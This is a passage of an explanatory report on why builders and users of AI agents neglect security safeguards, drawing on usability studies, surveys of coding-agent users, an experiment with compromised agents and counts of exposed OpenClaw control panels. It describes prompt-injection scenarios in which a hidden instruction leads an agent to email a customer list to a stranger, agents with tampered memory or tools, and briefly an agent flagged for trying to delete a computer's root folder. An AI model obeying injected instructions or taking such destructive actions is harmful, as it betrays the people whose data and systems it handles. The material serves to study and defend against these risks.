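A safeguard that takes time to build has another disadvantage, which is that people have to spend money on it before it protects them. *Decision Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, Siegel and Madnick, 2017) describes a simulation game, built at MIT, about when to invest in security. Players ran a company for five simulated years and tried to maximize profit. Each year they decided how much of the IT budget to spend on preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks. The company started with no protection, new protection took time to build, and old protection wore out. Five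 attacks came during each game, and having just one of 100 systems affected cut profits by 10%.

Players who invested early earned noticeably less at first and much more once the attacks began. Someone who judged the investment after a first year without attacks would have seen only the lower earnings.

Jalali and colleagues compared 38 professionals, who had an average of 15 years' experience in IT or cybersecurity, with 29 master's students who had none. Each person played for ten minutes with attacks at fixed times and ten minutes with attacks at random times, and could restart as often as they liked. The two groups' best scores didn't differ significantly in either version. The researchers' own test doesn't support their claim that the professionals did worse when the attacks came at fixed times.

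The study found no sign that experience helped, but with 67 players it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students also had more practice, completing a median of 12 games in each version while the professionals completed about nine. That may have mattered, since people who played more games reached higher scores in most of the comparisons. Both groups could also replay the same five years and try something else, which no real builder can do. The shop owner goes through each year once, and if it is quiet, she never finds out how her agent would have done in a bad one.

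### Near misses and the *Challenger* disaster

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Suppose the shop's agent follows a hidden instruction and tries to email the customer list to a stranger, but the email bounces because the file is too large. The owner could conclude that her agent is easy to fool, or that nothing bad happens when someone fools it. If one in ten such slips leads to a loss and the agent makes three a year, she can expect a loss about every three years. She won't see that risk if she counts only losses, because she hasn't had one yet.

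The best-known account of this problem concerns the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in 1986. *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (Pike, 2025) recounts that a presidential commission traced the accident to the failure of an O-ring, a type of seal, and found that NASA had ignored its engineers' warnings and relied on overly optimistic safety assessments. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely.

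In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process behind the launch "the normalization of deviance." Segal's *Diane Vaughan* summarizes it as a series of decisions that each seem reasonable but gradually redefine which risks an organization accepts. NASA's managers could treat each damaged seal as a sign that the shuttle could survive damage, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

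*Challenger* shows that near misses can lower caution, but it is one case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. Organizations also relax rules for years without harm, and some of those rules were unnecessary. The experiments on buttons and updates support part of Vaughan's account, since people in them took more risks after safe outcomes. But participants either lost points or didn't, with no near misses, so the results can't show whether a near miss reassures people more than an uneventful day. Barron and Yechiam found that losses made their students more careful for a while. Over the whole experiment, students pressed the risky button 56% of the time just after losing 20 points on it and 77% of the time otherwise. A near miss might also make people more careful if it feels like a loss, but less careful if it feels like a success.

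*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, applies Vaughan's idea to AI agents and argues that companies mistake the absence of successful attacks for good security. Major vendors acknowledge dangers such as prompt injection, but competition pushes them to release powerful agents anyway, and people bypass isolation, human oversight and narrow permissions for speed. Willison (2025), who had worried about the same problem, recommended the essay and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm that made headlines.

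This argument by analogy fits vendors better than non-specialist builders. NASA had written standards and engineers who objected when managers departed from them. The shop owner may never have had a standard, and nobody at her shop will object. If she began without safeguards, she didn't learn to drop them during her quiet year, though she may have concluded that she doesn't need any. The analogy may also understate the danger, because attackers look for weak agents, while nobody was trying to make the O-rings fail.

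### Why the feedback favors dropping a safeguard

Every day the shop owner notices the trouble a safeguard causes, but she often can't see how it helps her. For example, if she limits which addresses her agent can write to, it may sometimes fail to answer a genuine customer.

| What happens in a given week | What she notices with the limit | What she notices without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | Some unanswered customers | Nothing |
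| Someone tries to steal the customer list by email | Some unanswered customers | A loss if she detects the theft, otherwise nothing |

With the limit in place, a week when it prevents the theft of her customer list looks the same to her as a week when nobody attacks. Removing it immediately gets her customers their answers and makes her work easier. She would learn that removing it was a mistake only if she detected a theft. Jalali and colleagues similarly point out that companies have little motivation to invest in security if they don't detect any attacks.

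Approval prompts are a partial exception, because she may see a strange email and refuse to send it. But at sixty prompts a day and a 2% yearly chance of a successful attack, she would answer about 1.1 million prompts, almost all of them ordinary, on average, for every attack they might have stopped.

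## Effort, lost function and unclear responsibility as rival explanations

The shop owner may also leave out a safeguard she believes in because she does not know how to set it up, finds that it stops the agent from doing its job, or assumes that the company behind the agent has taken care of it. These three explanations concern how people see the safeguard, whereas those based on memory and experience concern how people see the danger. They therefore predict that some builders will stay unprotected even if they judge the danger correctly.

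In the test p × L × r > c, effort and lost usefulness both raise c. Unclear responsibility works differently, because someone can agree that a safeguard passes the test and still expect another person to provide it. It also differs from an externality, because people leave the work to others rather than the harm.

### Encryption that people tried to use and couldn't

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested whether ordinary people could protect their email with PGP 5.0, an encryption program whose interface was good by the standards of the time. The study recruited 12 experienced email users, including graphic artists, programmers and a medical student. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in a signed, encrypted email. Participants had 90 minutes and could consult the manuals.

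In PGP, the sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Seven participants used their own public keys instead, so their colleagues couldn't read the message. Another created new keys for all five colleagues and used those. One never worked out how to encrypt anything. Three sent the secret unencrypted by accident, and one of them seemed to believe that the program had encrypted it automatically. Sheng and colleagues counted only four of the 12 participants as having signed and encrypted a message correctly in the time allowed.

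The researchers had told participants to encrypt, and most spent a long time trying, so indifference to the danger can't explain these failures. The study is small and concerns one old program, but it is unusually clear evidence that difficulty alone can defeat people who want to protect themselves. The study can't show how many would have tried without being told. Whitten and Tygar expected few would, because people sit down at a computer to send email, not to manage their security, and they put off learning about security or assume it is working.

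Whitten and Tygar call security software usable if the people who need it reliably know what they have to do, can work out how to do it, don't make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it. An agent's control panel that opens without a password and displays no notice that it needs one fails the first requirement, regardless of how hard a password would be to set.

They also point out that once a secret has been exposed, even briefly, nobody can be sure an attacker hasn't read it. People usually learn software by trying things, and all three participants who sent the itinerary unencrypted did so while exploring the program. A builder who learns about permissions by experimenting with her real customer list risks exposing it in the same way.

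### How much trouble employees will accept

Passwords are much easier to use than PGP, but people can still have too many of them. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from employees of a technology company, and interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share may have been higher. One employee said he had to write his down because the company made him change it every month. The rule was meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but it led people to choose weaker passwords and leave them where others could find them.

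Adams and Sasse also found evidence for the rival view that people neglect security because they don't see the danger. One manager thought hacking wasn't a problem because he'd had "no visibility" of it. At the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, staff took exemplary care of their own passwords. Employees often considered customer databases less sensitive than email or personnel files. A shop owner who thinks the same way will put little effort into protecting her customer list, even when protecting it is easy.

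Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The reasons were mainly the burdens and benefits of compliance for the employees themselves, and those they perceived for the company. *The Compliance Budget* concludes that managers should treat employees' willingness to comply like a financial budget, which can run out. In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse adds that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden a researcher could measure, and that it accumulates from one task to the next.

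If this is right, people may reject a good safeguard because they already put up with others. Suppose the shop owner will tolerate ten minutes of security tasks a day, and her alarm, card terminal and online bank already take nine. She will refuse a new login step that takes two minutes, even if it would protect her better than anything she does now. She might accept it if her bank stopped asking for a code that achieves nothing. But the budget is a metaphor drawn from a few interviews, and they can't show that people have a fixed limit or how large it is.

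A larger study, *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), found that people broke rules they took seriously. It drew on 126 interviews at an energy company and 1,256 survey responses. Half of the employees shared passwords to give colleagues access to files, because changing the permissions "would take ages", and 53% had moved sensitive data on their own unencrypted USB drives.

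The survey described a team with a deadline in which some members couldn't open the files they needed. Arranging access would take about a week. The most popular of four responses, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to the whole team's mailing list. The people who chose it rated it the second most serious breach of policy among the four, at 4 out of 5.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that people can understand a risk and take it anyway, because respondents were rating how badly the action broke the rules, not how likely it was to cause harm. In their comments, most described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and the security risk as only potential. Kirlappos and colleagues also detected an unspoken belief that nothing bad had happened the last time. So effort and uneventful experience probably work together, since a week's delay is harder to accept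 when it is meant to avoid a danger that has never materialized.

Some employees had no practical way to comply, for example because the company-issued encrypted drives were too small for their files. A builder is in the same position if her agent program offers only full access to a mailbox or none at all. Even if she understands the danger and is willing to make an effort, she can't give the agent partial access.

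### Programmers who protect passwords when someone asks

People with more technical skill may still not think of security at all. Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn studied this in a series of experiments on how programmers store users' passwords. A careful programmer stores a hash instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that the site can check but nobody can easily turn back into the password. The programmer also adds random data, called a salt, so that two people with the same password have different hashes.

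*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) began the series with 20 computer science students, and a second study brought the total to 40. The students had to program the registration page for a university social network. Half received instructions that didn't mention security, and the others were told to store the passwords securely. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018) reports how many students tried to store them securely, and a later paper in the series reports how many succeeded.

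| | Not asked for security | Asked for security |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 20 |
| Tried to store passwords securely | 2 | 14 |
| Achieved at least some security | 0 | 12 |

The request mainly changed whether students tried. Of the 14 who tried after a request, 12 achieved some security, so most of them knew how to add it or could find out. All 12 copied code from elsewhere. Those whose programming framework included ready-made password protection mostly scored 6 out of 7 for security, while those who had to assemble it themselves scored between 2 and 6. Difficulty therefore affected how good the protection was, but it can't be the main reason that 18 of the 20 unasked students never attempted to add protection.

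Of the 28 students who didn't store passwords securely, 15 said they would have done so for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested that excuse by hiring 43 freelance programmers online. They posed as a start-up that was building a photo-sharing site and had just lost its developer. They asked some freelancers for secure storage from the start, and offered some €100 and others €200. (They paid everyone €200 in the end.)

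Freelancers who thought they were writing code for real customers produced work of about the same quality as the students'. Asking for security had a statistically significant effect, but the higher fee had no detectable effect. By mistake, the first 17 freelancers received code that already loaded two security components. Even with this hint, none of those who hadn't been asked for security provided it. Some freelancers later insisted that they would always store passwords securely, though they hadn't done so in their own first submissions.

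If a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers pointed this out and asked for secure storage. They then accepted anything that looked scrambled, as a client without security training might. Some freelancers used Base64, a way of rewriting data in different characters that anyone can reverse in seconds. Sophos News (2019) reports that only 15 of the 43 freelancers used a salt and the researchers found 16 examples of obviously copied code. Clients therefore get much more security when they ask for it, but those who can't check the work may receive something useless.

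Naiakshina (2020) repeated the experiment with developers employed at various German companies, because students and freelancers may not behave like regular employees. *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices*, an article on a security vendor's site, describes company programmers as often prone to shortcuts too.

The shop owner has no client or manager to ask her for security. If she builds her agent with an AI model, she is also in the client's position, because the model does the programming and she decides what to request. The experiments may not apply to her, since an AI model could add protection without being asked. But if it doesn't, she has to think to ask for it and then judge whether what she gets is real protection or the equivalent of Base64.

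### What gets in the way of people who develop agents

Das and colleagues developed the Security and Privacy Acceptance Framework in 2022 to explain why people do or don't adopt good security practices. It combines the explanations above and has three parts: awareness of the harm, motivation to act, and ability to do something effective. A person who lacks any one of them is likely to stay unprotected. By this account, the people who struggled with PGP mainly lacked ability, the employees with a deadline lacked motivation, and many of the students and freelancers who weren't asked for security never considered the problem.

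For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues used the framework to interview 35 developers at IBM who build agents for other people to use. The developers ranked five risks to their own product and explained their ranking. They then took one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against each. The researchers counted how many developers brought up each obstacle.

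| Obstacle | Developers who described it, out of 35 | Part of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Extra engineering work | 22 | Motivation |
| Safeguards that behave inconsistently | 17 | Ability |
| Limited ownership of the risk | 15 | Motivation |
| No mature safeguards | 13 | Ability |
| Loss of agent performance | 12 | Motivation |
| No good way to assess the risk | 10 | Ability |
| No established practice to follow | 9 | Awareness |
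| Time pressure | 9 | Motivation |

Teams had to maintain the safeguards after release, as agents changed and attackers found new ways to inject prompts. Developers also worried about inconsistency, because many safeguards are themselves AI models. One developer said that "you are introducing another point of failure", since both the model doing the work and the model checking it can make mistakes.

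Limited ownership usually meant that another team had built the risky component. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw, and the team that owned the tool didn't consider fixing it a priority. Another described himself as "the tech guy" and saw regulatory concerns as the organization's responsibility. The nine who mentioned a lack of established practice had to work out for themselves which harms mattered, often with no senior colleague who had built an agent before.

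These numbers don't rank the causes of neglect. One developer could mention several obstacles, and an obstacle that developers mention often may have little effect on what they do. Lee and colleagues also recruited only developers who had already worked on reducing risks, so the results exclude people who had never thought about them, like most of the unasked students. People also tend to give interviewers explanations they are comfortable with. "It would have taken too much engineering" is easier to tell a researcher than "it didn't occur to me", and the freelancers' claims about their own habits show how unreliable such accounts can be.

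A simple effort account doesn't easily explain how developers ranked risks. They sometimes gave a risk higher priority because they didn't know how to reduce it, and lower priority when the remedy looked straightforward. For example, one put leaks of company data near the top because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Difficulty evidently doesn't always make people ignore a risk, although a risk's rank in an exercise doesn't show how much work a team does on it.

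The developers cared most about risks that threatened their product's success, such as unreliable answers or customers losing trust, and less about wider harms such as job losses. But 14 of them worried about leaks of personal or company data. One ranked personal data leaks highly because clients were always concerned about them, which suggests that harm to others gets more attention when paying customers complain.

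### Safeguards that make an agent less useful

Many safeguards for agents reduce what the agent can accomplish, because attackers want to exploit the same abilities that make it useful. Lee and colleagues found that developers often made agents safer by making them less like agents. They required human approval for some actions, removed tools, gave the agent easier problems or replaced its free choices with fixed steps. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Another team had adopted an agent because it could adapt to different requests, and then turned it into a "predefined workflow".

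The lost function can justify skipping the safeguard. In the earlier invented example, the expected loss from attacks on the shop's agent was £80 a year for the owner and £880 for the owner and her customers together. Suppose she values her time at £15 an hour. An extra hour of work each week then costs her £780 a year.

If she stops the agent from reading mail from strangers and answers it herself, she might spend two hours a week, worth £1,560 a year. That is more than the total expected loss, so she would be right to refuse this safeguard even if she cared about her customers' money as much as her own. Even a safeguard that removed all the risk would be worth at most about 68 minutes of her time a week, or about six minutes if she counted only her own losses.

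A cap on the refunds the agent can send might take the owner only five minutes a week, when a customer is owed more than the cap allows, which costs her £65 a year. The cap is worth having for the owner and her customers together if it removes more than about 7% of the expected loss, but for her alone it has to remove about 81%. Loss of function can therefore justify rejecting some safeguards but not others, and a builder who concludes that "security makes the agent useless" has probably considered only expensive safeguards.

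Some of the IBM developers found narrower limits that preserved most of the agent's usefulness. One agent could use both a confidential sales database and Google Search, but its developer never allowed it to combine the two. The shop owner could let her agent read the customer list and answer strangers, but not in the same task. Other developers made actions reversible so that a person could undo mistakes, but some actions can't be undone, such as sending the shop owner's customer list to a thief.

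These designs take more skill than switching a tool off. Someone who doesn't know how to build a narrow limit has to choose between a crude one and none, so they can seem unmotivated when they lack the skill. If an interviewer asked the shop owner why she had no safeguards, she might say that they get in the way of her work, which would be true of the ones she knows how to use.

### Leaving security for the review

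AI coding assistants now do much of the programming that Naiakshina's students did by hand. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers with one to five years of experience about security, then watched 14 of them use an assistant for a programming task. They could add a page for updating user profiles, start a new project, or fix a fault that mixed up different people's uploaded files. The instructions didn't mention security.

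None of the 14 asked for security in their first prompt, although they had just spent part of the session discussing it. (One passage of the study puts the number who left it out at 12.) Only two later caught a security problem not mentioned in the task. One noticed that the assistant's code would let any user change another user's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack he hadn't considered.

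Bappy and colleagues describe this as a move from preventive to reactive security. An engineer who writes code by hand can consider an attack while deciding how each part should work. An engineer who uses an assistant tends to ask for working code and look for flaws afterward, when time is short and the program already seems finished.

The evidence that AI caused this change is limited, because the researchers didn't watch anyone work without an assistant. Naiakshina's students also left out security when they weren't asked for it, years before such assistants were common. Assistants may add to the problem by giving programmers less contact with the code, and so fewer chances to notice what is missing. The engineers disagreed about whether AI had made them more or less aware of security. One admitted he had become lazy and no longer read code line by line. Another said he wouldn't have accepted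 the same result in his real job, so the low stakes of the session may account for some of the neglect.

Experience changed how the engineers talked about security more than what they did. More experienced engineers named specific types of flaw, while junior engineers more often described security as something to catch in review. But only two engineers found problems, one of the six who had started work before AI models were widely available and one of the four who had started as the models spread. None of the four who had always worked with AI found any. With so few people, and nobody with more than five years' experience, the study could have detected only an enormous difference. It isn't evidence that experience is useless, and it is even less informative about people with no training.

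Several engineers had invented their own protections without guidance from their employers. One took away his agent's permission to change files after it made edits he didn't want, and another insisted on reviewing each change separately. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse's *Learning from "Shadow Security"* reported a similar habit among employees of a multinational company, who made their own security arrangements instead of following the official rules. Non-specialist builders may do the same, but without training they will find it harder to tell a safeguard that works from one that only feels reassuring.

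### Which barriers apply to non-specialist builders

Almost all the participants in the studies of programming and agents were trained developers or computer science students, and the PGP participants and office workers weren't building anything. Conclusions about the shop owner are therefore inferences, and some of the barriers apply to her much better than others.

Lack of ability should be a bigger obstacle for her. Most of the students who tried to store passwords securely succeeded, but they could program. Someone who has never heard of a salt can't search for code that adds one or recognize a bad answer from an AI model. Reactive security suits her particularly badly because she may be unable to read the code, whereas a professional who forgets about security in the first prompt can still find the flaw in review, as two of the 14 engineers did. She could ask the assistant what was still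 wrong, as one engineer did, without any technical knowledge, but she would have to judge the answer.

The shop owner is also less likely to have anyone prompting her to think about security. Eleven of the IBM developers prioritized risks that could bring fines or legal trouble, and others responded to clients' concerns. IBM has an internal AI ethics board, and a cybersecurity team there had flagged one developer's agent for trying to delete a computer's root folder, which holds all its files. Nobody checks the shop owner's automation. The law may well apply to her customer data, but she won't think about security because of a legal duty she doesn't know about.

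Engineering effort is harder to predict. Many of the IBM developers' complaints came from large products with many tools, models and users, while the shop has one agent. The owner may be able to limit its refunds with one setting, or by using a different payment account with little money in it. But a developer is paid to work on safeguards, while she gives up an evening. How much work she faces depends heavily on what her agent program offers, since a limit that takes a minute to choose from a menu might take her days to build.

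Loss of function probably matters about as much to the shop owner as to an IBM team, and she will feel it sooner. She answers the extra emails the same night she restricts her agent, whereas the IBM team's customers put up with the inconvenience and its developers may hear about it weeks later. But she knows her own business, so she can often see which abilities she can remove without missing them, such as sending refunds when the agent only chases late invoices.

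When one person runs everything, conflicts between teams mostly disappear, and so do rules from a distant security department that she might resent or evade. She can drop a useless precaution without asking permission, and she bears part of the loss herself, unlike an employee who shares a password. These are reasons to expect a sole owner to be more careful than the office workers, if she knows what to do.

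Responsibility can still be unclear between her and the companies that supply her agent. She may reasonably assume a product sold to small businesses is safe without added safeguards, while its developers assume she will supervise it. The IBM developers disagreed about this. One called his agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it didn't work well. Another didn't think an employee should lose their job because of an agent's mistake. If the shop owner's supplier takes the first view and she takes the second, each will leave the safeguard to the other.

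## What people who run agents know and what they do

Even if a supplier should have built in more safeguards, the person running an agent can often still refuse the agent's requests to act. To do so, they have to check the request and recognize what is wrong with it. Researchers have recently asked people how often they check these requests, and observed what people notice when an agent misleads them.

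### Developers who know of incidents and approve anyway

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents, which write software, run commands and read files for their users. They recruited respondents over five weeks in August and September 2026, first through LinkedIn posts and referrals and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half of the respondents used agents daily, and the median respondent had used them for a year. About 53% worked as software developers or engineers, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States.

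The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They removed 122 for faults such as missing answers, duplication or failed attention checks. They then removed 251 from the LinkedIn group that were completed in less than 13 minutes, because the survey was designed to take 20 to 30, and seven more after closely reading suspicious submissions. Strict screening was sensible because respondents could earn $6 and AI models can now fill in surveys, but it may have removed some honest people who answered quickly. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment groups, which is some reassurance because the time limit removed nobody recruited through Prolific.

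Respondents reported how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. 64% often approved at least one type this way, including 36% who did so for using the internet or connected services and 21% who did so for reading passwords or other sensitive files. People who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote weren't clearly more careful about actions: 61% of them often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Someone answering an approval prompt has to predict what an action will do while in the middle of a task, whereas code can be reread later.

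People who knew about incidents were not more careful. Most respondents (73%) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as AI-written code with passwords left in it. Of these, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incident or worrying practice.

Wu and colleagues express the gap as an odds ratio. A group's odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. In the aware group, 103 people often approved without close review and 44 didn't, so the odds were about 2.3. In the other group, 20 did and 26 didn't, so the odds were about 0.8. The ratio between them is about three, and it fell slightly to 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78) after the researchers adjusted for recruitment group and for how often and how long people had used agents.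 The difference in likelihood is smaller than the odds ratio. Going by the raw percentages, aware people were about 1.6 times as likely to often approve without close review.

Respondents who were more concerned about agents' risks were not clearly more likely to use safeguards. Most were very or extremely concerned about leaks of personal data (68%), excessive permissions (64%) and unsafe commands (62%). None of the 80 comparisons between a kind of concern and the use of a safeguard was statistically significant. But because most respondents were already worried, a survey of this size could easily miss a modest effect of worrying more. More concerned respondents did tend to take some precautions of their own, such as removing sensitive details before giving the agent a task.

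The most common safeguard, used by 63%, was approval or a warning before risky actions. Just over half (53%) restricted what the agent could reach, and only 20% logged or audited its actions.

### Why knowing more needn't make people careless

These results fit poorly with a simple availability account, which predicts that people who can recall an incident will take more care. But they don't show that knowledge makes people careless, because Wu and colleagues asked about knowledge and habits at the same time and can't tell which came first.

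Heavier use could explain both findings, because someone who works with agents all day hears more about what goes wrong and also answers more approval requests. The adjustment accounts for part of this, but the survey didn't count requests, and "daily use" can mean five or 200. A developer who gets 200 may often approve requests without reading them and still read more than a developer who gets five.

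Loose habits may also have come before awareness. The question about awareness covered worrying practices as well as publicized attacks, so respondents could have been thinking of their own projects. Developers who let agents run freely have more chances to find a password in the finished code, and they would then appear in the survey as aware of incidents.

Habituation is a third possibility, and it fits earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings the more often they saw them. Experienced users may have stopped reading requests after seeing thousands of harmless ones, for the same reason the shop owner might drop a precaution after a quiet year. Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for future research.

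Some developers may be protecting themselves by watching the agent work instead of checking each request in advance. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's records of millions of sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. In the survey, 57% said they watched their agent's output and stepped in when necessary.

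Watching an agent is a better way to catch mistakes than attacks. Respondents mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), and only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. Risky commands may have been rarer, but an agent that does its visible job well while sending a file to a stranger would give a person who watches for mistakes little reason to interrupt.

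People who gave agents more freedom also showed no sign of compensating with closer review or more safeguards. They approved actions without close review more often in 48 of 77 comparisons, and their use of safeguards did not differ significantly in any of 110 comparisons. But the survey did not cover an important protection, lists of harmless actions that users can approve in advance, or whether an unreviewed action could have done any damage. Approving a command without reading it is reasonable if the agent is working on a copy of the project with no real data.

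The survey included only people who were still using agents, which could create the pattern by itself. For example, there might be 100 developers who have heard of an incident and 100 who haven't, with 50 careful people in each group. If hearing of the incident persuades 30 of the careful ones to give up agents, a survey of current users would find that 50 of the 70 who know of it are careless, or 71%, compared with 50% of the other group. This difference would appear even though hearing of the incident made nobody careless and made 30 people much safer.

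People may differ in what they call a close review. A developer who knows what an attack looks like may admit that a ten-second glance isn't a close review, while a less informed colleague may count it as one.

The survey is therefore weak evidence about cause, but it counts somewhat against hearing about incidents having a large protective effect, since some other factor would have to be masking that effect. Applying even this to non-specialist builders is an inference. The shop owner has no code to review, and she answers requests about emails and refunds, which she understands better than most developers understand a long command. One result may still apply to her. Developers who examined a line-by-line display of the agent's changes were less likely to approve four of the more dangerous types of action without scrutiny, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check.

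### Noticing when an agent misleads its user

People who do look may still not notice anything wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people on Prolific work with compromised AI agents without telling them the agents were compromised. Participants did ordinary jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a set of résumés, answering email or planning a trip, with agents whose inputs, memory or tools had been tampered with. Each participant did three of the nine tasks in about 40 minutes.

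Each participant saw one of three warnings: a single notice at the start, a small reminder with every reply from the agent, or an alert that stopped their work and required them to acknowledge it when the agent produced suspicious output. Afterward, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something, all participants | IT and technical professionals | Everyone else |
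|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder with every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts the work | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Fewer people could explain the attack than noticed it. With the opening notice, 2.7% noticed the attack and explained it correctly, and with the interrupting alert, apparently 17.2% did. Only 24% recalled seeing the opening notice.

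Li and colleagues describe these figures as shares of participants, but the numbers fit shares of tasks. The opening notice row lists 183 people, and 8.6% of them would be 15.7 people, whereas 47 of their 549 tasks is 8.6%. The other rows work out the same way. Counted by person, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once in three tasks. This is less dramatic than the headline figure, but most people still missed every attack.

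The comparison between warnings has three weaknesses. The study describes random groups of 101, 103 and 99 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60, so it is unclear whether the warnings were assigned entirely at random. The interrupting alert had an advantage it wouldn't have in real use, because it appeared when the output was suspicious. A real program has to detect the attack before it can warn anyone, and it will miss some attacks and raise false alarms. Some participants may also have said they noticed something unusual because an alert had just told them so.

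Even with that help, they noticed nothing in three-quarters of the tasks. The alert seems to have helped more when the work was easier to check. The detection rate rose from 6.3% with the opening notice to 40% with the alert when the agent wrote a cover letter, and from 9.8% to 50% when it searched the web. In the email task, the closest to the shop owner's situation, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. People can see mistakes in a cover letter by reading it, but to check a mailbox they have to work out what should have been there. People who missed the attack sometimes came away trusting the system more, because they took the warnings as a sign that somebody was looking after their safety.

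Li and colleagues call the lower rates among IT and technical professionals the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of what an agent produces and take the process behind it for granted. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that professionals noticed less is weak. Across all three warnings, they noticed something in about 12% of their tasks and everyone else in about 15%. Chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in five, and more often after accounting for each person having done three tasks. A safer conclusion is that a technical job gave people no visible advantage. These professionals also weren't necessarily trained in security.

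Participants who said beforehand that they often double-checked an AI's work noticed problems about as often as those who said they rarely did (8.3% and 8.2%), and confidence in spotting problems made no clear difference either. This is a reason to be cautious about Wu and colleagues' survey, which measured care only by self-report. Participants who distrusted the agent during a task noticed problems more often (23% against 7%), but some of them probably distrusted it because they had noticed something.

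The experiment is more useful as a measure of how well human attention works as a safeguard, which is the r in the test p × L × r > c, than as evidence of underinvestment, since missing an attack isn't the same as underinvesting in protection. Suppose that approval prompts at the shop would catch 10% of attacks. If the owner and her customers together expect to lose £880 a year, the prompts would prevent £88 of that. Answering sixty prompts a day at one second each takes about six hours a year, which costs her £91 at £15 an hour. Reading an email takes longer than a second, so the real cost would be higher. The 10% is an assumption, since participants judged finished work rather than answering prompts, and a request to send the whole customer list to an unknown address might be much easier to spot. But if the figure is roughly right, an owner who stops reading her prompts gives up less protection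 than it seems.

### How many OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet

OpenClaw makes it easier to see what people do when researchers aren't questioning them, because anyone can search the internet for its control panels. Several firms did so in early 2026 and got very different counts.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of installations Censys could see grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week at the end of January. The security firm SecurityScorecard started from a similar search, and Techzine reports that the firm's total rose from 24,034 to more than 40,000 while it was preparing its study. The news story *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives the total soon after the study came out. The security blog CyberDesserts (2026) used Censys data for the end of March.

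| Time in 2026 | Source of the figure | Installations | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Web pages with the control panel's title |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard, first search | 24,034 | The same kind of search |
| When its study was finished | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | More than 40,000 | Not stated in the news account |
| About 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in the news story | More than 135,000 | Not stated in the news account |
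| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Machines that answered a probe that day |

Timing explains part of the spread, since a program whose installations multiply twentyfold in a week will have different totals on Monday and Friday. Growth can't explain the whole gap, because *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 500,000 for late March, about eight times the number of machines that answered Censys at the end of that month. Differences in counting method probably explain much of the rest. A search for a page title misses panels with a changed title, while a running total can include installations that have since disappeared, or count one twice if its address changes.

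These totals also include protected agents. Censys found that most of the panels it reached required a token, which works like a password, but Brian Krebs's March investigation found hundreds of panels leaking their keys. Even a panel with a login page is a risk, because a flaw in the program may let an attacker past it. Techzine reports that most of the installations SecurityScorecard found were running versions older than the corrected one of 29 January. That was less than two weeks after the correction, and at a similar point more than two-thirds of the web servers Rescorla studied were also unpatched.

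An internet search can't find people who ran OpenClaw safely on a computer at home, so nobody knows how many there were. Without that number, nobody can calculate from the totals what share of owners were careless.

### Whether the owners opened the panels or the software did

Reports disagree about whether OpenClaw opened its panel to the internet by default. Techzine and SiliconANGLE (2026), both describing SecurityScorecard's study, wrote that OpenClaw accepted connections from every network unless its owner restricted it. Censys wrote that it accepted connections only from the machine it ran on, and that its documentation recommended a secure tunnel for connecting from elsewhere. If Techzine and SiliconANGLE are right, the owners of exposed panels merely kept a badly designed default, whereas if Censys is right, somebody had to change the setting.

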